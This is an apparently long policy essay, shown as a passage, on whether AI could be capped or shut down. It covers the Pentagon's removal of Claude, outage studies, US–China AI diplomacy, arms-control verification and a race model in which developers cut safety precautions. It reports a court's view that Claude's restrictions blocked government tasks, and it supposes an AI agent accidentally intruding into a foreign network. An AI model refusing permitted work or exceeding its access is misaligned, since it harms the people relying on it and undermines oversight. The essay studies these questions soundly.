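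Some estimates are much higher. The economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of that year. That category includes ordinary office computers, and the calculation didn't subtract imports. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan estimated the same month that AI-related companies had produced 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's launch. Both estimates are more than a year old, and neither shows how much of the growth or returns would be lost under a cap. Data centres could still earn money by running existing models, although companies would have little reason to build the largest training clusters.

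Armed forces depend on progress in another way. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worries about being left with a model that has fallen behind the frontier. Falling behind matters mainly because a rival might keep advancing. A freeze that both sides could verify would remove much of that disadvantage, but a freeze by one side would leave that side with all of it.

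### How the Pentagon removed Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to remove an AI model from one of its largest users. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior official as saying that a break with Anthropic would require an "orderly replacement".

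Later that month President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The military had six months to complete the phase-out, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

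CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes the order that followed on 6 March. Commanders had 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to do the same for their Pentagon work. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that units could ask to keep Claude longer in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", but only for critical missions with "no viable alternative".

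At that point Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon used it mainly to sort and summarise intelligence reports, partly inside Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting. American forces were using Claude in the war on Iran. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn compares it to a chatbot on top of existing software, with no direct connection to weapons. Staff also used Anthropic's coding tool to write software, including some of the workflows in Maven.

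Installing a different model is quick, but security approval, rebuilding workflows and retraining people take much longer. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing Claude in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

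Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that some users resisted giving up Claude. Staff were delaying the change, and one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Other users had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with Excel. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved "months ago". BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, a month after the deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

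The replacements came from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said some users preferred the new models. But Michael had led the talks with Anthropic, and Palantir sells customers the ability to switch models, so both men had reasons to say the change went smoothly. The complaints in March came from anonymous staff who liked Claude, so they aren't neutral evidence either.

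Still, the Pentagon removed a model that its staff wanted to keep, in wartime, in well under a year. The episode shows how hard it was to switch suppliers, which can be far easier than doing without AI. If a limit had covered every supplier, nearly every critical mission would have had "no viable alternative", and the exemption could have left the limit with little effect. The closest evidence about working without a model comes from the staff who went back to Excel, but nobody seems to have measured how much they lost.

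The case is still in the courts. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users, so the Pentagon couldn't be sure it would work when needed.

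Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. Whatever the court decides, the law at issue covers only what agencies and their contractors use for government work, so it gives no one the power to switch a model off for the public.

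### When chatbots go down

Outages also provide evidence, because users lose a service without warning and researchers can compare users' work before and after. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers with activity on Ethereum, a blockchain that publicly records when traders release new automated trading programs and when those programs trade.

On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer traders than usual released new programs. The number was again down by a third two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use traded normally throughout. The traders evidently relied on AI to write their software, and the rebound suggests that they postponed some of the work instead of abandoning it.

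The finding that live trading continued doesn't carry over to most businesses. Trading programs have to act within milliseconds, so they can't wait several seconds for a chatbot's answer. A company whose chatbot talks to customers would lose that service at once. Workers who only take advice from AI may lose less. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for months. When it failed, they kept up their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from it.

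Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had mixed effects on programmers' productivity. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Experienced programmers in Italy became less productive on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. But ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time, so not many of them can have built their work around it.

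More recent evidence comes from a very small study in South Korea. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users to go four working days without chatbots. The participants put tasks off, dropped some and accepted lower standards in others. One said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Several also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

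People can postpone a difficult task for four days, but often not for a month. Over a year, they would relearn skills and employers would hire. The daily cost of a shutdown would therefore probably rise at first and fall later, and an outage of a few hours is a poor guide to either stage.

A run of technology failures in November 2026 showed how much people rely on computers, but it did not show what switching AI off would cost, because AI was not what people lost. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack was involved, and Microsoft said that AI had not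 caused its outage.

### Who would resist a limit and who would welcome it

The costs of limiting AI would be easy to see and would fall heavily on a few companies. Five companies with $3 trillion in commitments can calculate what they would lose and pay people to prevent it. The benefit, a lower risk of disaster, is spread across everyone, and if the limit works, there is no disaster to point to. This is a common reason small groups with a lot at stake defeat policies that would help the majority.

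Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already do against regulation. He cites Leading the Future, a political fund that AI investors and executives launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, and an AI company that apparently paid for an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. He thinks executives who believe in AI's promise and expect to gain enormously from it will oppose limits even if the risk to everyone else is high. He treats this influence as easier to reverse than society's dependence on AI.

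The Pentagon case is weak evidence that governments can override such opposition. The government won even though fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the appeals court, some from industry associations and many from civil-liberties groups and former officials, and only one supported the government. But Anthropic's competitors stood to gain from its removal, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. A cap on everyone's training would give the companies a common interest in fighting it.

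AI's harms could push opinion the other way. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The study attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and names AI only as a possible cause.

If AI is responsible for those missing jobs, people who can't find work, and their families, would have a reason to support limits on AI. But employers would have fewer trained people to fall back on if AI stopped, so they would depend on it more.

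*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that a majority of Americans held that view. People can think so and still want to keep the chatbot they have, so the poll is better evidence of support for a cap on new training than for a shutdown. It also didn't establish what respondents would give up for either. Public opinion can change quickly after an accident or a recession, but a company that has stopped training junior staff would need more than a month to replace them.

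### Thirty days without AI

One possible measure of dependence on AI would compare the output lost in 30 days without new models with the output lost in 30 days without any AI models. There seems to be no official estimate of either loss, but a rough calculation shows how much they could differ. Suppose only the 16% of American employees who use AI daily would be affected, they produce as much as the average employee, and new models increase AI's contribution to their work by half each year. US output is about $2.6 trillion a month.

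| Output each daily user would lose without AI | Cost of a 30-day shutdown | Cost of a 30-day freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% of the month's output ($41 billion) | at most 0.07% ($1.7 billion) |
| 30% | 4.8% ($124 billion) | at most 0.2% ($5 billion) |

The percentages in the left-hand column are guesses. The calculation also leaves out AI that runs without an employee, lost construction work and any fall in share prices, which could be severe if investors thought the freeze would become permanent. But on these assumptions a shutdown costs 24 times as much as a freeze, so a country could become quite dependent on existing models while a training cap remained affordable.

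The pandemic is one reference point for the economic loss a government might accept. US output fell by about 8% in the spring of 2020, partly because governments closed businesses to contain the virus. For an AI shutdown to reduce output as much, the 16% would each have to lose half their output. If the total loss would be greater than roughly 8%, a threat to switch off the chips as a last resort would be hard to believe. Essential services need a separate measure, because a hospital that can't work safely without AI for a day is a problem however little it adds to GDP.

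The Census Bureau could add a question about a 30-day loss of AI to its business survey. The answers would probably be too low, since participants in Oh and colleagues' study often underestimated how long tasks would take without a chatbot. AI companies could give statistical agencies their usage records, which researchers could compare with output during outages. Drills would be better still. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union already make banks prepare for losing an important technology supplier, and could ask some banks to work without AI for a few days. The drill would have to block every model at once, because employees who can switch to another one lose much less.

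## Signals in United States–China relations, 2026

A country able to freeze its AI development would still want its main rival to freeze too. In 2026, President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In the same months, both governments kept restricting each other's access to technology. Observers could argue that the rivalry is hardening or that the two sides are cautiously repairing relations, depending on which events they count.

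### From Beijing to Washington

The May summit dealt mainly with trade. It led to a Board of Trade, through which each country would cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. The White House said in September that the board had begun operating. But the Chinese commerce ministry said the board first met on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

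Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the two countries held talks on AI in September as part of a round of trade consultations. China called this the first dialogue on AI, although American and Chinese officials had already met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. The Geneva talks never had a second round. Because the new talks are attached to the trade talks, they could collapse along with the current trade truce, which lasts only until 10 January 2027.

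The United States was less cooperative in public than in the talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Two days before the summit talks, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

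According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed at the summit to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

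The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss systems far more capable than people. Neither government defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

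Officials also disagreed about where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Both governments could still accept a two-country agreement, since the United States objects mainly to global bodies and China has not ruled one out.

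### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026: *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). A day later, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, the Russian agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. He called these "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Trump had moved some way from his September post, at least in words.

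Bessent described a more specific result, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of it in one interview. In the first, humans would always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second would allow a general to approve an attack and then let drones choose their own targets, which the first would forbid.

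No written statement from the talks contains either version, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). When President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the commitment the same day. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a text, neither government can hold the other to what was said.

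### The missing November round

Neither government seems to have announced that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no date for the round. On 24 November a caption to an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month.

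Either government could still say that it had kept its promise, because the September text committed them only to an "exchange". The technical conversations or the leaders' discussion in Shenzhen might count as one. If officials met privately, they have not published a result.

The incident channel was also unfinished in November, about six weeks after the two countries agreed to establish it. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that they "are establishing" it. Nobody has said publicly who would answer an alert or what would happen next. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese government network, for example, Beijing would need to know quickly that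 nobody in Washington had ordered it.

Bessent wanted the talks to cover safety checks on advanced systems before their release, extending them from sharing information to agreeing safety rules. China's public summary did not mention such checks, but Abiri, writing for a Chinese audience, also proposes that the talks turn next to developers' duties before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. A delay of a few weeks doesn't put that modest goal out of reach. A second missed date would be more worrying, especially if the leaders' expected meeting in Miami in mid-December also passes without a date for the talks.

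### The dispute over distillation

Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reports that the companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, so a company can break its contract without breaking the law. One unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar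 with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If American companies manage to block distillation, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year if the official is right, and the lag should change much less if the other two are. But the November chip rule affects some of the same companies, so a longer lag could come from either the rule or the block on distillation.

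American developers who think Chinese companies are copying their models through distillation will be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near their data centres as part of an agreement. But both governments might want to work together against distillation, since a third country or a criminal group could use it to copy Chinese models just as easily.

### Restrictions on both sides

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The companies chose the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to adapt. The chairs consider using them a security risk and warn that removing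 them later would take years. They want to ban the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead.

The report binds nobody, and the chairs who wrote it will presumably lose their posts in January, since the Democrats won Congress in November. It still matters because suspicion of Chinese technology is common in both parties. Congress could do something more lasting through the annual defence bill. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Congress was considering stricter chip controls as of 3 December. A later president would find controls set by law harder to trade away, because only another act of Congress can repeal them, whereas the Commerce Department can withdraw its own rules.

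China's most powerful restrictions are on minerals. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes the White House saying in September that it was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", so they evidently had not recovered.

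Beijing still wants its companies to buy domestic chips, and Bessent gave this as the reason for the "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, Chinese regulators intervened, starting with a commerce ministry investigation in January 2026.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists discussed inspection and test bans at the Pugwash conferences, often before their governments were ready to. If AI researchers can't meet, the two governments will have fewer people who understand both the technology and the other side's worries about it.

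Each government is also gathering partners. The United States has an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked about it on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (China News Service, 2026). China had founded its own AI organisation in July, with no major Western democracies among its members.

### Which signals deserve weight

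In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon describes two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It can spend resources immediately, for instance by moving troops, or it can make a public commitment that it would suffer for breaking. Other governments learn little from a statement that involves neither, because a government would make it whether or not it was sincere.

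By the same reasoning, a government's act in 2026 deserves more weight if it had a downside for that government, more still if the government carried it out, and the most if it would be hard to reverse.

| Event | Direction | Cost to the side acting | Carried out? | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US allows H200 sales (January) | Cooperation | Moderate | Yes, but Nvidia stopped shipping in November | Licences easy to stop, delivered chips impossible to recall |
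| US advisory on distillation (September) | Rivalry | Low | Yes, as a warning | Easy |
| AI dialogue (September) | Cooperation | Low | One round | Easy |
| AI incident channel (September) | Cooperation | Low | Not yet in November | Easy |
| Agreement on military decisions (November) | Cooperation | None so far | No written text | Easy |
| US rule on rented chips (November) | Rivalry | High | In force | Possible, but customers may have moved to Huawei |
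| House chairs' report (November) | Rivalry | Low | Recommendations only | Easy |
| Chip controls in the defence bill (December) | Rivalry | High if passed | Not passed | Hard |
| Chinese limits on rare earths (since 2025) | Rivalry | Moderate | Yes, partly suspended | Possible, but buyers will look for other mines |
| Chinese pressure to use domestic chips | Rivalry or self-reliance | High | Yes | Harder as factories open |

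The rivalry appears to be hardening. The two governments have carried out several restrictions that also hurt themselves, while most of their cooperation consists of promises that require little of them. The H200 sales are the main exception, but they supplied few chips before they stopped.

Another reading would compare 2026 with 2025 instead of adding up the rows. In 2025 the two countries fought a tariff war and China cut off much of its rare earth supply. In 2026 their leaders met three times, and neither cancelled a meeting over the distillation advisory, the chip rule or the spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive. Xi met Trump on the day the chip rule took effect. The table leaves out things that didn't happen, such as a cancelled summit, which would have been an easy way for Xi to show anger. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think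 tank, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on lower-level talks suggested an effort to make stability last.

The two readers would disagree most about chips. The first sees the rental rule and China's push for domestic chips as steps towards two separate AI industries that share no interests. The second sees a contest for the lead that could continue under an agreement. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, but he told CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

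The second reader is probably right about diplomacy, since the two governments communicate more about AI than they did a year earlier and have at least agreed to warn each other about accidents. But the first reader is right about technology, because each side keeps reducing its dependence on the other and so has less to lose from a break. The table is nearly useless for judging the prospects of a verified cap, because neither government has publicly proposed one in these talks, so neither has had to accept or refuse inspection.

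### Enemies who inspected each other

Rivalry does not by itself prevent an agreement. In May 1972 President Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Less than three weeks later, in Moscow, he signed the first limits on nuclear missiles.

The START treaties went much further. The first, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads and allowed inspectors onto missile bases. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened it with covers over the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the two sides had completed 328 when the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. In 2022, while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia's full-scale invasion, Russia refused to resume inspections.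 It suspended its participation the next year, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

START is an unusual success. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to agreements that would save states the money they spend building weapons. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that nobody is cheating, but the same information can help an enemy attack. If detecting cheating requires more monitoring than a state can safely accept, no deal is possible, even if both governments sincerely want one.

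Coe and Vaynman test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, the clearest case, UN inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to check that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the forces protecting him, so he had reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had little left to hide. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but three cases can't prove that the same obstacle explains most failures.

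The covers solved much of the problem for missiles because the treaty limited the number of warheads, while each side most wanted to protect their design. Declaring the location of a large AI data centre gives away little, because satellites can already see it. But a rival that read the centre's training code could copy better methods from it within weeks, and the distillation dispute makes American companies especially likely to fear this. Counting chips or limiting the connections between them would reveal much less than reading the code.

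China would also have reason to refuse because a full list of its chips would show American investigators which ones smugglers had supplied, and the serial numbers could lead back to the sellers. China would probably want a promise that the United States would not use the list to prosecute suppliers or tighten its export controls. The Soviet Union had a similar fear about the Baruch Plan's survey of its resources.

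As relations between the United States and China worsen, each government can imagine more harmful uses for what inspectors learn, so it will accept less inspection. Better verification methods reduce how much inspectors need to see. If these methods improve faster than relations deteriorate, an agreement could become possible while the two countries remain rivals.

### What a real break would look like

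A war over Taiwan would be the clearest break in relations, since it would probably end even information sharing. Fighting could also destroy or cut off the factories that make nearly all advanced AI chips.

A suspension of the AI dialogue would be hard to interpret, because it could be temporary. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and in November 2023 agreed to restore them. It would be more serious if one government sent an alert about a dangerous AI system and the other refused to reply, because the channel would have failed when it was needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

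A government that refused all inspection in principle would threaten a verified cap on AI training most directly. Trump opposes global rules, but he hasn't gone that far, since he says he wants joint guardrails with China. A government can also reject one proposal because its terms are bad without ruling out inspection altogether. A law that barred foreign inspectors from AI data centres on any terms would be a much stronger sign. Even such refusals can end, as the Soviet Union's did. It accepted no more than token inspection on its territory for most of the Cold War, then let Americans watch the gates of a missile factory under a treaty signed in 1987. That change took about forty years, while a fixed cap on AI training might stay effective for only two or three.

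## Whether more AI actors make agreement harder

The missile treaties needed only two governments to agree. An AI agreement might need more parties, because more countries and companies are getting close to the frontier. The number depends on whether one counts developers, chip owners or countries.

### Who counts as an actor

When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points. Google's best model scored 50 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The frontier had two developers by overall score, but five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Meta) each came first in at least one of the nine tests that the index combines. The order also changes quickly. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reported that a new Google model led in the first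 week of November with 60 points.

The list is longer if it includes every developer within about a year of the frontier. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, at least eight developers had a model that scored as high as OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of April 2025. Five were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and three were Chinese (Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai). DeepSeek's V3.2 scored less than a point below o3, and its later models are stronger.

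Amazon has since joined them with Ergo, which Raschka placed 177 days behind the frontier. France's Mistral and China's Xiaomi probably belong too, which would bring the total to about a dozen developers. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China but scored below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

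Far fewer companies own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Including Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled to China would lower the 2025 share only to about 69%. Epoch AI also finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

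| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Developers holding the top five places in October 2026 | 2 |
| Developers leading at least one of the index's nine tests | 5 |
| Developers within about a year of the frontier | about 12 |
| Companies that own 71% of AI computing power | 5 |
| Countries that have 82% of AI computing power | 2 |

Capability can spread while compute stays concentrated, because catching up takes much less compute than leading. Maier (2026) reports in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. At about 2.5 H100s each, that is roughly 9,500 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million for all its work at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

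Chip ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Anthropic rents a data centre from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. That share could grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together now use 20% of the world's computing power, and quadruple their use each year while the total triples, they will use about 80% in five years. Computing power could then become more concentrated among the leading developers even as more developers match last year's best models.

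### Why large groups find it hard to cooperate

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to get something all their members want. Suppose an actor can take a precaution that costs it $10 million and benefits the whole group by $100 million. In a group of five equal members, its own share of the benefit is $20 million, so it will act even without an agreement. In a group of 20, its share is only $5 million, so no member will take the precaution alone.

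Critics such as the political scientist John Chamberlin replied that some benefits don't shrink when more people share them. Avoiding an AI disaster is one of these, since making Canada safer doesn't make Brazil less safe. But Olson's problem still arises in another form, because pausing achieves less when there are more developers, yet each one gives up just as much. A pause by one of two equal developers stops half of frontier development, while a pause by one of 12 stops only a twelfth.

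In 1985 Kenneth Oye applied this kind of reasoning to states, as did Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane in a separate article. As more states take part, terms that suit them all become harder to find, cheating becomes more likely, and cheats become harder to punish. Punishment is a particular difficulty for AI agreements. Under a cap between only the United States and China, the United States could resume its own training if China broke the cap, and that threat might deter China from cheating. With a dozen parties, resuming would also hurt the ten that had complied. Imposing sanctions also takes effort, so each party might wait for another to do it.

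The economist Scott Barrett asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) which treaties can survive without a world government to enforce them. In a simplified version with ten countries, each country that shows restraint gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself.

Three countries can gain by acting together, since each gives up 2.5 and receives 3. If one left, the other two would each give up 2.5 to receive 2, so they would stop too, and the one that left would lose its gain. But a fourth member would do better to leave, saving 2.5 and losing only 1, because the other three would carry on without it. The treaty therefore stays at three members, which gain 0.5 each, although all ten countries would gain 7.5 each if everyone took part.

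If restraint costs 9.5 instead, all ten countries will join, because the treaty collapses if even one leaves, but each gains only 0.5. In Barrett's more general model, too, a treaty can keep many members only when it achieves little more than the countries would achieve without it.

One dangerous AI model could undo every other country's restraint, whereas pollution falls a little with each country that cuts its emissions. A government that believes this has less reason to leave an agreement, since it would destroy the safety it hoped to gain from the others' restraint. But the agreement then works only if every party complies. If each party has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% with two parties and 54% with 12.

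### A race with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between AI developers who have no agreement. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. That team's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

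A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. In exchange, it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain and the risk balance:

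s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity between them both lower safety. A high μ raises it, because skill then matters more than the speed gained by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster that the three formulas give when enmity is 0.5:

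| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Extra teams usually make disaster more likely. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts precautions if the runner-up is close behind, and a close runner-up is more likely with more teams. The exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and with five teams a weak one is unlikely to win. In all cases, disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

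Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. With two teams that know nothing and μ at 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from zero to 50%.

AI developers today are probably nearest to the last row, since they can compare their released models on public tests within days, though they know less about rivals' unreleased models. If they are near the last row, each new developer near the frontier adds to the risk. Sharing information to build trust can also add to the risk, because rivals who learn how close they are can become less careful if no agreement follows. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach, and they recommend encouraging teams to merge or to agree on common aims.

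The model simplifies the race by assuming one finish line, a winner who takes everything, and no government able to step in. It shows why the teams might want an agreement but not how hard one would be to reach.

### When a few parties are enough

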